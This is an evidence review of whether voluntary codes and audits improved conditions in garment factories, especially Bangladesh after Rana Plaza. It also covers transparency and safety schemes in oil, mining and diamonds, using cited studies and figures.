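The clothing and footwear factories did better than average on safety and working hours. Managers at all 12 reported significant safety improvements. Workers largely confirmed this and described fewer accidents and better health. Ten of the 12 factories had cut working hours. In India, the codes achieved no more on union rights than workers' committees at four of the six factories, none of which had a union.

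Some workers were unhappy with the results of the codes. Shorter hours often meant less pay, and migrants without children tended to want all the overtime they could get. Two of the Vietnamese factories stopped hiring 16- and 17-year-olds because the code restricted the work that people of that age could do. Many workers and managers thought this was a mistake, since the families needed the money. Contract workers generally gained less than permanent staff.

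The study probably makes codes look better than they were. Several suppliers declined to take part, and Barrientos and Smith acknowledge a possible bias towards the more progressive ones. Such a bias would make the result on unions more damaging, because codes had added no union members even at factories willing to let researchers in. The findings also depend on people's memories of what had caused a change, and many interviewees had never heard of the ETI.

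### Wages in Indonesia

Wages rose much more in Indonesia, where campaigners targeted the factories that supplied well-known brands. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or industries with wage growth elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. It found large real wage increases at the targeted firms. An earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), put the rise for unskilled workers at 50% after inflation, but this included the effect of a higher national minimum wage as well as that of the campaigns.

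Harrison and Scorse found no significant effect on overall employment, although economists often warn that forcing up wages in poor countries will put people out of work. The targeted firms' profits and investment fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse explain in the 2004 version that hiring at the surviving plants made up for the closures. Some workers who lost jobs at small plants may still have been unable to get jobs at large ones.

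These wage increases shouldn't be credited to codes, because Harrison and Scorse measured what happened where campaigners applied pressure and couldn't separate out the effect of the brands' own monitoring. Their related article uses factory data from 1990 to 1996, a period that includes both the campaigns and Nike's first code. As in South Africa, companies were responding to a threat to their reputation, and a code may have been only one of their responses.

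### What changed at Gap when orders were at stake

Until 2016, a factory that failed Gap's audit received extra help and closer monitoring, and was hardly more likely to lose Gap's business than one that passed. This approach followed the advice of many academics, who argued that suppliers break codes mainly because they don't know how to do better, and that threats make them hide problems.

In mid-2016 Gap continued to help factories, but its purchasing staff also began telling those that failed audits to pass the next one or risk losing their orders. The staff usually allowed one more chance. New managers had taken over the programme, and pressure on the industry had grown since the collapse of Rana Plaza, a Bangladeshi factory building, killed more than 1,000 people in 2013. In 2017 and 2018 Gap dropped more than 40% of the factories that had failed twice in a row, according to the Rotman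 Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can*.

Amengual and Distelhorst studied audits of 1,366 factories in 33 countries from 2010 to 2019. Comparing all the factories that failed with all those that passed would have introduced a selection effect, so the researchers used regression discontinuity, which compares factories just below a fixed passing score with factories just above it. Managers can't control their factory's exact score, because it depends on details such as which payslips an auditor happens to pick. The two groups are therefore very similar, except that one received a failing grade. If that group does better at the next audit, the failing grade and what came with it are probably the cause.

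| Period | What a failing grade brought | Effect on the next score, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Extra help | −1.2 | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016 | Extra help | −2.2 | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019 | Extra help and a threat to orders | +11.6 | 2.8 to 20.4 |

With help alone, failing made no detectable difference. With the threat added, it raised the next score by 11.6 points and made a factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass. (Gap changed its scoring in 2015, so a point in the first row isn't worth exactly the same as a point in the others.)

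Factories might only have become better at fooling Gap's auditors. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only audits by Better Work, a programme run by the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation. Its inspectors arrive unannounced and generally don't know how brands turn their findings into grades. Failing again had almost no effect before the threat and a large one, 29 points, after it. That figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 38 audits, but the result makes cheating a less likely explanation.

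The threat worked on suppliers with something to lose. Failing raised the next score by about 26 points at factories that had supplied Gap for six years or more, but had no clear effect at newer suppliers. The published version of the study, *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025), adds that suppliers improved most when they faced strong competition within their product category. Gap often bought more than a third of a factory's output, and a brand that buys 2% would probably get less attention. Supplier relationships are also shorter in some places, averaging two years in one study of Bangladesh's clothing industry.

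Gap audited every factory in the study, including those that passed, so the near-zero result for the earlier years measures only the effect of a failing grade. It doesn't show that conditions would have been just as good with no audits. The case that the threat worked also assumes that nothing else important changed in 2016, and there is too little data from the 18 months just before it to help much. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, such as Gap's move towards fewer and larger suppliers, and none explained the result.

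Even with the threat, most failing factories were still some way from full compliance at the next audit. Average violations fell from 21.6 to 16.3 per factory. The most serious kind fell by the largest proportion, from 0.8 to 0.2. Part of the improvement is probably chance, since factories often fail when an audit happens to find more violations than usual.

### Changing how factories work

Nike got different results by changing how its suppliers made clothes. Locke and colleagues had noticed that factories scored better the more often Nike's staff visited them. This held even when the researchers counted only visits by staff who had no role in enforcing the code, and who were often helping the factory improve quality or efficiency.

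In the mid-2000s Nike began introducing lean manufacturing, a system that Japanese carmakers had developed, at its clothing suppliers. Lean factories train workers to take on more responsibility, including stopping the line when they see a defect. Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke (2017), in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, followed more than 300 factories in 11 developing countries and compared changes at those that adopted the system with changes at the rest. Adoption was associated with a 15-percentage-point fall in violations of labour standards, mainly those on wages and working hours, but had no effect on health and safety.

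This makes sense if overtime is largely a problem of planning. A factory that schedules its work well and makes fewer mistakes has less to catch up on at night. Its managers also have more reason to keep workers they have spent money training, as Locke and colleagues heard during their fieldwork. Neither change adds safety guards to machines. However, Nike did not choose the factories at random, so some of those that adopted lean manufacturing may have had managers who would have improved conditions anyway.

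### Are safety and shorter hours enough?

Defenders of audits argue that fewer injuries and shorter hours are worth having even though codes have failed on union rights, and they are right about safety. An auditor can see whether a fire exit is clear, a factory can usually clear it without losing money, and workers in several countries confirmed that such conditions had improved. But Gap's auditors were still finding low-severity problems with exit routes in 43% of their audits.

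The evidence on hours is weaker because it comes from what managers and workers told researchers, and from records that factories have a reason to falsify. Where hours fell, workers often earned less, because codes had done almost nothing to raise wages to a level workers could live on without overtime.

Codes still did little for union rights as they matured. IOD PARC (2015), a consultancy that evaluated the ETI almost a decade after Barrientos and Smith, found that members still acted mostly on "visible" principles such as safety and child labour. A post on the ETI's own website, *What links Euro 2016, ITUC's Global Rights Index and worker safety*, credited members with progress on wages, hours and child labour, but said that 20 years of codes had made little difference to workers' right to organise.

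Auditors are only partly to blame for this. Vietnam had no independent unions for workers to join when Barrientos and Smith did their research, and a brand's code could not create them. Audits are also poor at detecting the problem, because an inspector can count union members but can't easily find out that workers were too frightened to start a union.

The defence of codes and audits is weakest where it treats union rights as separate from safety and hours. Workers know when a supervisor locks an exit or changes a time card, while an auditor is in the factory for only a day or two each year. But workers need to be able to complain without losing their jobs. None of the studies of Nike, Gap or the ETI tested how much a union would have affected the conditions that auditors measure.

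The closest test is an experiment in Bangladesh, reported in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. Boudreau worked with 29 international clothing companies and retailers that bought from 84 factories there. Local law already required the factories to have safety committees, and the buyers began enforcing that requirement at a randomly chosen group of them. Those factories complied with the law more fully than the others, and their safety improved.

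## Did a binding agreement make Bangladesh's factories safer?

The buyers in that experiment had joined forces after the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building on the outskirts of Dhaka that housed five clothing factories. The collapse, on 24 April 2013, killed 1,138 people, according to the International Accord's *10 years since the Rana Plaza collapse in Bangladesh* (2023). In May a different group of brands, mostly European, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract with trade unions. No law required brands to sign, but unions could take any brand that signed to binding arbitration, in which an outside tribunal makes a final decision. Factories later repaired most of the hazards that the Accord's inspectors found, though it is hard to say how much the arbitration clause contributed.

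### What the audits had missed

Some of the factories in Rana Plaza supplied companies that had codes of conduct and paid for social audits. In *Lost in Translation*, Doorey (2025) describes the case of Loblaw, Canada's largest retailer, whose code required suppliers to obey the law and keep a safe workplace. Its supplier New Wave worked on two illegally constructed floors. Loblaw hired the auditing firm Bureau Veritas but chose its "basic audit", which did not cover the building's structure. In 2011 the auditors nevertheless reported that a seventh storey was under construction, and sent photographs of illegal floors jutting out over the original building. Over two years they recorded 30 violations of Loblaw's code, including New Wave's failure to produce a business licence, but Loblaw did not follow up on any of them.

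Victims sued Loblaw and Bureau Veritas in Ontario for negligence. In 2017 a judge dismissed the case, finding that Loblaw had no duty to protect its supplier's workers, and ordered the plaintiffs to pay more than 2.3 million Canadian dollars in costs. The judge also commended Loblaw for having a code of conduct. Doorey objects that this rewards companies for codes they don't enforce.

The German firm TÜV Rheinland audited another Rana Plaza factory, Phantom Apparels, in June 2012. According to OECD Watch, which tracks complaints against multinationals, survivors and campaign groups later alleged that the audit report had described the building's construction quality as good. TÜV Rheinland replied in *Bangladesh* (2018) that social auditors have no expertise in structural engineering and that its audit did not cover the building's structure. The German government office that handled the complaint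 agreed. If they are right, a factory could pass such an audit even if its building was close to collapse.

Social auditors check fire exits, but that did not save the workers at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. The Italian firm RINA certified the factory on 20 August 2012 under SA8000, a labour standard owned by Social Accountability International, which confirmed the date in its *Q & A* (2012). Three weeks later the factory burned, and more than 250 people died. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* quotes a bereaved parent as saying that workers could not get out.

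Campaigners had proposed a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh's factories before Rana Plaza collapsed. In October 2012, six months before the collapse, Gap refused to sign it after long talks and kept to its own monitoring, according to a history by the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups.

### How the Accord worked

Forty brands signed the Accord at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions also signed. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) gave brands and unions an equal number of seats on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.

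The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for a company, a union or a factory. It could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing. Inspectors had two weeks to give each report to the factory's managers, its workers' representatives and the brands, and six weeks to make it public. Nike and Gap, by contrast, had treated their audits as internal records.

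Each report listed repairs with deadlines, and every brand that used the factory had to insist on them. If the factory refused, the brand had to send a notice and then a warning, and finally stop buying from it. Because all signatories had the same duty, the factory could lose all its signatory customers at once, so it had reason to heed a warning from even a small one.

Brands also had to negotiate prices and terms that made the repairs financially possible for their suppliers, or find another way, such as a loan or a direct payment. For the first two years they had to keep up their orders from their main suppliers, if this made commercial sense. They had to make factories keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs closed the building. Each brand contributed up to $500,000 a year to the programme, depending on how much it bought.

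A union that thought a brand was breaking the agreement first took its complaint to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to an arbitrator, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the arbitrator's decision. The workers in Rana Plaza had no such power under Loblaw's code.

### A rival scheme without the unions

Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because of union participation and the arbitration clause, as Boudreau explains in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. They set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Its members, including Walmart, Target and Gap, accounted for most North American clothing imports from Bangladesh. The Alliance also inspected buildings and required repairs, and a factory it suspended lost every member's orders.

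The table compares the schemes around the fifth anniversary of the collapse, using figures from the American broadcaster PBS and the development news site Devex.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Brands and unions | Companies |
| Could unions take a member to arbitration? | Yes | No |
| Factories | 1,600 | 666 |
| Share of hazards repaired | 84% | 90% |
| Factories cut off | 96 | 168 |

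The Accord's engineers found more than 130,000 problems, including unsafe structures, bad wiring and a lack of safe fire exits. They had 50 factories temporarily evacuated because of serious structural concerns. When the Alliance closed in December 2018, it reported that its factories had fixed 93% of their faults and that 428 had finished all their repairs (New Age, *Alliance announces end of its tenure*, 2018). Many factories can therefore still have repairs to finish even when the overall repair rate is high. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) describes the Accord's gains in building safety as dramatic but also reports substantial delays.

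Repair rates also rise when a scheme drops its worst factories, even if nobody fixes anything. The Alliance covered fewer than half as many factories as the Accord but suspended far more, which may explain part of its lead in repair rates. Workers at a suspended factory may be no safer, because it can keep producing for other buyers.

Even so, the Alliance, the companies' own scheme, seems to have got hazards repaired about as well as the Accord, which included unions and arbitration. Both sent inspectors to look for dangers that social audits had left out, and both could cut a factory off from a large group of customers at once. These features probably explain most of the repairs. But the Alliance might have been weaker if the Accord had not existed, since its members had to show that they could manage without a binding contract.

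Factories that supplied neither group came under a government programme, which made much less progress. Devex reported that by February 2018 only 14% of the programme's 754 factories had fixed more than half of their problems. Part of that gap may be a selection effect, because factories that sell to large Western brands tend to be bigger and better able to pay for repairs.

### The arbitration cases

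The arbitration clause was meant for brands that signed the Accord and then did little to make their suppliers comply. IndustriALL and UNI brought a case against one brand in July 2016 and against a second in October. They argued that the brands had neither made factories fix hazards on time nor ensured that the factories could afford the work, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

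In September 2017 a three-member tribunal ruled that it could hear both claims and planned a hearing for the following March. One brand settled in December and the other in January, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). IndustriALL reported that the second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for supply chain workers.

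These cases are the best evidence that the contract could make a reluctant brand pay. Both brands settled before the tribunal decided whether they were liable, presumably because they thought they might lose. The victims who sued Loblaw, by contrast, ended up owing money.

But arbitration was slow and fairly cheap for the brands. Each case took more than a year to settle, and the unions depended on a law firm that worked for free. The $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 per factory. The tribunal also kept the brands' names secret, so neither brand lost customers over it. The agreement had about 200 member brands, but the unions brought only two cases in five years. This could mean that most brands complied or that the unions couldn't afford to bring more cases.

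### What happened to conditions and wages

Repair rates don't show how workers' jobs changed. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, estimated this from six rounds of Bangladesh's Labour Force Survey between 2003 and 2016. They used a triple-difference method, which makes three comparisons:

1. They measured how conditions for garment workers changed after the collapse in the four districts with most of the export factories.
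2. They subtracted the change for other workers in the same districts, to remove anything that affected those districts in general.
3. They subtracted the same gap between garment and other workers in the rest of the country, to remove anything that affected garment workers everywhere.

What is left should be the effect of the international response on factories that export. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, enough to move a typical worker from the middle of the range to about the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. Wages rose by about 10%. The measure of conditions combines sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, work-related injury and illness, dangerous conditions and harassment, according to Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*

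This is the combined effect of everything that followed the collapse, including the Accord. Buyers became warier of small subcontractors, and the government raised the minimum wage for the least skilled garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month. The Accord did not set wages, so it probably contributed little to the rise in pay.

The wage result is also less secure than the one on conditions. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020), compared garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries that had followed similar trends before the collapse. Conditions again improved, by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose by 20% in 2013, but in 2016 they were 25% lower than the comparison predicted.

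### A randomised test of enforcement

Boudreau's experiment gives firmer evidence, but on a narrower question. It tested the effect of enforcing a 2013 law that required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Owners had resisted the law, and the government had done little to enforce it.

The Alliance introduced its own enforcement in stages, which let Boudreau randomly choose which factories went first. The 41 factories in the first group received two days of training for committee members, then six months of close monitoring. They had to send proof that their committees were meeting and assessing risks, and factories that repeatedly failed to send it moved closer to suspension. The other 43 factories went through the programme after the study.

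Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations and a measure of safety by 0.16, both small effects. At the 62 factories with clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%. Official registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor, probably because people had become more willing to report them. Boudreau found no sign that wages, jobs or productivity suffered.

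Well-managed factories accounted for most of the improvement. Badly managed ones did not get safer, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A few months after the close monitoring ended, compliance was still higher than in the comparison group, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

The experiment can't show what the Alliance achieved overall, because the comparison factories were also in its building-safety programme. It also can't show whether committees prevent deaths, because nobody died at any of the 84 factories during the study. The Alliance paid for part of the research, but none of the funders could block its release.

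### Who paid, and who gained little

The Accord's brands had promised to make repairs affordable, but factories paid for most of the work themselves, according to the 2020 paper by Bossavie and colleagues. Buyers were pressing for lower prices at the same time. Some factories raised their workers' production targets to cover the cost, and others closed.

*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) estimates that the response to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. Total garment employment did not noticeably fall, so the missing jobs are mostly ones that growth would have created. The estimate therefore depends on how fast the industry would have kept growing, which is very uncertain after decades of rapid expansion. Some of the closures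 were desirable because the factories were dangerous. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a large part of the burden of making factories safer fell on people who never got a factory job.

Many workers got no protection from either scheme. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2017) counted 2,256 factories in the Accord and the Alliance, out of more than 7,100 that produced for export. The covered factories were larger than average and employed about 63% of the workers. Small subcontractors, where conditions are generally worse, were less likely to be covered.

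The Accord also did little for workers' bargaining power, even though unions helped to run it. Anner found that the number of recognised unions grew after the collapse, but the growth had stalled again by 2018. Pay is also still in dispute. Lawler (2026) reported in November, in *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers*, that after protests over the minimum wage, the Clean Clothes Campaign had asked all brands that buy from Bangladesh to support the workers.

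### From Bangladesh to Pakistan

The brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018, again with binding arbitration. A local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the work in Bangladesh in June 2020. According to the International Accord, by April 2023 the Accord and the Council had carried out nearly 56,000 inspections at more than 2,400 factories, and the factories had fixed over 140,000 safety problems.

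The scheme, now called the International Accord, has since expanded to Pakistan, where engineers carried out trial inspections at seven factories in Karachi and Lahore in late 2022. By September 2026, 300 companies had signed the Accord, the most so far, according to *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord* (Lawler, 2026).

The Accord's growth has revived an objection about national sovereignty. In *Who Controls Pakistan's Factories?*, Naqvi (2026) argues that Pakistan has to balance international safety standards against national oversight and the competitiveness of its exports. The original Accord was open to this criticism because it gave the Bangladeshi government and factory owners seats only on an advisory board. The 2018 agreement gave both a say in when a national regulator would be ready to take over.

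A capable national inspectorate would have an important advantage over the Accord because it could also protect workers in factories that don't supply any signatories. But the slow repairs under Bangladesh's government programme suggest that handing the Accord's work to the government too early would have left workers in more dangerous buildings.

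## Did codes in oil, mining and diamonds change practice?

The Accord's inspectors could return to a factory and see whether it had repaired a fire exit. Codes in oil, mining and diamonds mostly deal with problems that are harder to inspect, such as bribery, killings by security forces and the small chance that a dam will collapse. Four international schemes have led governments and companies to publish far more information and adopt new procedures. It is much less clear whether they have reduced corruption, violence or deaths.

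| Scheme | Who joins | What members must do | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (2003) | Governments | Publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay and what the government receives | The initiative's board | Suspension or removal |
| Kimberley Process (2003) | Governments | Keep diamonds that fund rebels out of trade | Other members | A ban on exports |
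| Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights (2000) | Companies, governments and campaign groups | Prevent abuses by the people who guard their sites | Other members | A complaint within the initiative |
| Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management (2020) | Mining companies | Manage mine-waste dams safely | Companies, with independent audits planned | Pressure from investors |

### Following the money from oil and mines

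The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) grew out of anger about secret oil money in Angola. That secrecy led Global Witness, which investigates corruption and conflict over natural resources, to start campaigning for international disclosure rules in 1998, as Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala recount in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?* (2017).

When a government joins the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), it has to publish what it receives from oil, gas and mining companies, and the companies have to publish what they pay. An independent administrator then compares the figures. If an oil company reports paying $100 million in royalties but the ministry reports receiving $90 million, a national group of officials, companies and civil society organisations has to find out whether the difference comes from a bookkeeping error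 or theft. The EITI has since extended its standard to cover licences, contracts and the people who ultimately own the companies.

The comparison can only reveal money that goes missing between the company and the treasury. If an official takes a bribe for awarding a licence, or steals from the budget later, the two figures still match. *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Papyrakis and colleagues, 2017) lists this among the reasons the scheme might do little about corruption.

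The EITI's board checks member countries through a process called Validation, which gives each a score out of 100. A very low score can lead to suspension or removal. The *2025 Progress Report* says 55 countries were taking part and the board assessed 12 of them that year. Angola scored 63.5 and Iraq 55.5.

The board does use these penalties. It suspended Ethiopia in July 2022 for missing a reporting deadline, and it has since removed Myanmar and Honduras. But the military had seized power in Myanmar, Ethiopia's national group had stopped meeting, and the Honduran government had largely stopped engaging. Removal is a weak penalty for a government that has already lost interest. Nigeria, a large oil producer that still takes part, is a better test. In June 2026 the board refused to postpone Nigeria's Validation by a year, even though a report that Nigeria considered critical would not be ready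 until October, according to ThisDay's *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (2026).

### More disclosure

Rustad and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of the EITI and recorded whether each study judged the EITI a success on the goals it examined. Many studies covered several goals. The table shows some of the results.

| Goal | Number of findings | Share reporting success |
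|---|---|---|
| Countries able to report, and reporting on time | 15 | 73% |
| Public understanding, debate and influence | 14 | 14% |
| More foreign investment and aid | 7 | 71% |
| Less corruption | 13 | 15% |
| Better governance, development and living standards | 10 | 0% |

Counting verdicts is a crude method because a weak study counts as much as a strong one. Some studies also concluded that it was too early to tell. But if the count is biased, it probably favours the EITI, because 73% of the studies the EITI commissioned reported success, compared with 52% of peer-reviewed studies.

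Angola joined the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative in 2022, and its first two reports revealed that its oil-backed loans from Chinese investors came to $16 billion that year. The terms of the loans are still unclear, and confidentiality laws keep some tax and payment data secret.

*An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Fenton Villar, 2022) cites a report that EITI disclosures uncovered nearly $10 billion in missing tax and royalty payments in Nigeria. According to Papyrakis and colleagues, the EITI's secretariat credits the scheme with helping to recover almost $500 million. The two figures may cover different years, but the large gap suggests that missing money is easier to find than to recover. Some researchers also doubt that the EITI drove Nigeria's reforms. They think the government had already begun them and used the scheme to win goodwill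 from the West.

### Did corruption fall?

The main statistical studies disagree. *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool, Walter and colleagues, 2016) examined the first 16 countries to comply fully with the EITI's rules, using World Bank data from 1996 to 2014. On most measures of governance and development, these countries did no better after complying than before, and no better than other countries. Sovacool and colleagues suggest four reasons: the scheme's narrow mandate, its voluntary nature, resistance from the people involved and its dependence on a strong civil society.

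Papyrakis and colleagues asked a different question and found a more favourable result. They studied yearly changes from 2002 to 2011 in Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which draws on surveys and expert assessments. Corruption tended to get worse in countries that depended heavily on minerals, and the researchers estimated how much of this effect disappeared when a country committed to the EITI. In one model, the mineral effect was 0.243 and commitment offset 0.185 of it, or about 76%, so corruption still worsened, but more slowly. Among countries that had gone further and become formal candidates, the offset was larger than the mineral effect.

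This could be a selection effect, because governments that already want to reduce corruption may be more likely to join. Papyrakis and colleagues controlled for income, economic growth and democracy, but a government's willingness to reform is hard to measure. They also acknowledged that the scheme was too new to study longer-term changes, which would have made it easier to rule out other differences between countries.

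Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Papyrakis and colleagues found that progress slowed once countries reached full compliance, the stage that Sovacool and colleagues studied. Rustad and colleagues describe research on Liberia and Azerbaijan, where improvements stopped after both reached compliance in 2009. Before then, their governments risked international embarrassment if they failed to comply. Afterwards they had little reason to fear removal, because the EITI wanted to show that it had many compliant members.

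Fenton Villar, however, found the strongest improvement among fully compliant countries. He used an index that combines 17 surveys and is easier to compare over time than the World Bank's, whose scale changes every year. To reduce selection effects, he gave more weight to non-members that had resembled members at the start. But *Transparently corrupt?*, a conference paper that also uses an index comparable over time, reports that corruption did not fall after countries joined, and that it rose in poor autocracies. Better data have not settled the question. All these indices also measure perceptions, so a report about missing billions could make a country look more corrupt even as stealing from it becomes harder.

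The EITI probably helps in some countries, especially where someone acts on its reports. *Identifying Key Enabling Factors for Successfully Leveraging the EITI Process* (2026), a study funded by the German development ministry (BMZ), found that perceived corruption had fallen in several member countries, including Senegal and Zambia. It also concluded that transparency has limited impact without enforcement. Its case studies of Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo drew on only six interviews in total, so they are weak evidence for why results differ between countries.

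Clare Short, who then chaired the EITI's board, argued in 2015 that evaluators should look at what the scheme itself achieves instead of "large overarching developmental goals". That is partly fair, because the EITI can't prosecute corruption or build schools. But its founding principles say resource wealth can support sustainable development and reduce poverty, so researchers have good reason to check whether members are making progress toward those goals.

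Critics also worry that the EITI delayed compulsory disclosure by letting opponents say that a voluntary scheme was already dealing with the problem. Companies that disclose voluntarily may have reason to want a law. *Self-regulation, corruption, and competitiveness in extractive industries* (Tang, Elfenbein and Pasipanodya, 2025) found that transparent firms were at a disadvantage until disclosure became mandatory, and then gained a substantial advantage over their competitors.

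### The Kimberley Process and Zimbabwe's diamonds

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly by selling diamonds. The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, was meant to stop those sales. Governments choose whether to join, but they implement it through national law, so a diamond company in a member country can't opt out. Each government certifies that its rough diamond exports contain no conflict diamonds, and members trade rough diamonds only with one another. Global Witness counted more than 75 participating countries.

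The scheme defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. If a government's soldiers kill people to take control of a diamond field, the field's diamonds fall outside the definition.

In 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields and killed around 200 miners, according to Global Witness. The Kimberley Process banned sales from Marange but later lifted the ban. In 2011 the Process's chairman, Mathieu Yamba, approved exports without the required consent of all member states, as the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Politics, Principles and Practice* (2011) describes. Campaign groups walked out of a meeting in June and boycotted the next one, in Kinshasa. Yamba replied that the meeting would go ahead and he would work with whoever wanted to.

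Global Witness helped set up the scheme but left in December 2011, calling it "an accomplice to diamond laundering". Agence France-Presse's *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011) reported that the decision to endorse unlimited exports by named companies in Marange finally prompted the group to leave. Global Witness also accused the scheme of failing to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and of tolerating years of rule-breaking by Venezuela. A broader definition would not have solved those two problems, because members were already failing to enforce the existing rules.

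Defenders of the scheme could reply that it was meant to cut off rebels' income from diamonds, and that many governments would never have joined if it had also judged their own armies. The diamond industry's frequent claim that more than 99% of diamonds are now conflict-free relies on the narrow definition, under which stones from Marange can qualify. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, before the scheme began, so the trade in conflict diamonds would have shrunk even without it. The certificates may have made it harder for later rebel groups to sell diamonds, but the 99% figure is poor evidence of that.

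The diamond industry also promised a system of warranties that outsiders could verify. It has not delivered one, according to Global Witness' *Kimberley Process*, a later account of the scheme.

### Guards, police and soldiers

Oil and mining companies often rely on private guards, police or soldiers to protect remote sites. In 2000 the British and American governments, with companies and campaign groups, set up the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights. FIDH's *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights* explains that the principles were a response to abuses by guards and security services in countries such as Colombia, Nigeria and Indonesia. A company that joins is supposed to assess the risks around its sites and manage private and public security in a way that respects human rights.

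The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *VPI Governance Rules* (2024) require members to submit an annual report "describing efforts to implement" the Principles. The initiative's *Verification Framework Governments* (2019) adds a complaints process, which the secretariat mediates, and a procedure for verifying that members are meeting their responsibilities. Both operate within the initiative. Companies' reports are largely confidential, and the public mainly sees the secretariat's summary. The UK government publishes its own reports to make the initiative more transparent.

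The summaries show that companies have adopted the Principles, but not whether the Principles have prevented any violence. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *2023 Annual Reports Highlights* (2024) says that all reporting members had endorsed the Principles in their corporate policies, and that putting them into practice "continued to be challenging". To measure an effect on violence, researchers would need to compare the numbers of killings, injuries and wrongful arrests around members' sites with those around similar sites elsewhere.

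Amnesty International left the initiative because it saw no measurable progress by the companies. Other groups stayed, including International Alert and Search for Common Ground, which work locally with companies to build peace. IHRB's *Moving Beyond Voluntarism* argues that such initiatives need both critics and organisations that help put the rules into practice. This is a reasonable defence of staying, since a campaigner outside the initiative can't easily help a mine manager deal with the local police. But when companies keep their results confidential, the public has to trust them that the work is succeeding.

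### Mine-waste dams after Brumadinho

Mines store their waste, called tailings, behind dams. In January 2019 one of these dams collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 272 people. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an industry body, then worked with the UN Environment Programme and a UN-backed investor group on a common safety standard. They launched the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020, according to *International Council on Mining and Metals releases tailings progress report*.

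The Global Tailings Review's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* is much more specific than the Voluntary Principles. It has 77 auditable requirements covering the whole life of a dam, according to Mining Indaba's *Safer, smarter, stronger* (2025). It also requires companies to publish information about their dams, but lets them withhold confidential commercial or financial details. ICMM's members promised to bring the dams whose failure would do the most damage up to the standard by August 2023, and the rest by August 2025.

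Investors pushed companies to sign up, as they had over South Africa. The Church of England's pension board found that companies committed to the standard made up about 52% of the value of all listed mining companies. Including companies that were still reviewing it, or that followed a similar Canadian standard, raised the total to 113 companies and 64% of that value. The board also said it would publish the names of 126 smaller companies that had not confirmed they would adopt the standard. Such pressure works best on companies that depend on large investors, so it may not affect state-owned mines and small private ones.

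The companies missed their final deadline at many sites. In 2025, 67% of the 836 ICMM members' facilities covered by the standard conformed fully and 33% partially, according to Creamer Media's *ICMM report shows full GISTM conformance lagging* (2025). In Africa, 62% of 115 facilities conformed fully. ICMM acknowledged that the work was taking longer than expected.

A partial score could mean anything from a missing document to a serious weakness in the dam, so the overall percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous these 276 facilities are. Dodgson points out in *ICMM publishes report on members' collective progress towards full conformance with GISTM* that the figures also come from the companies' own disclosures. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a new Global Tailings Management Institute is supposed to oversee independent audits and certification. Its first chair, a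 former chief executive of the mining company Anglo American, knows the industry well but may not reassure its critics.

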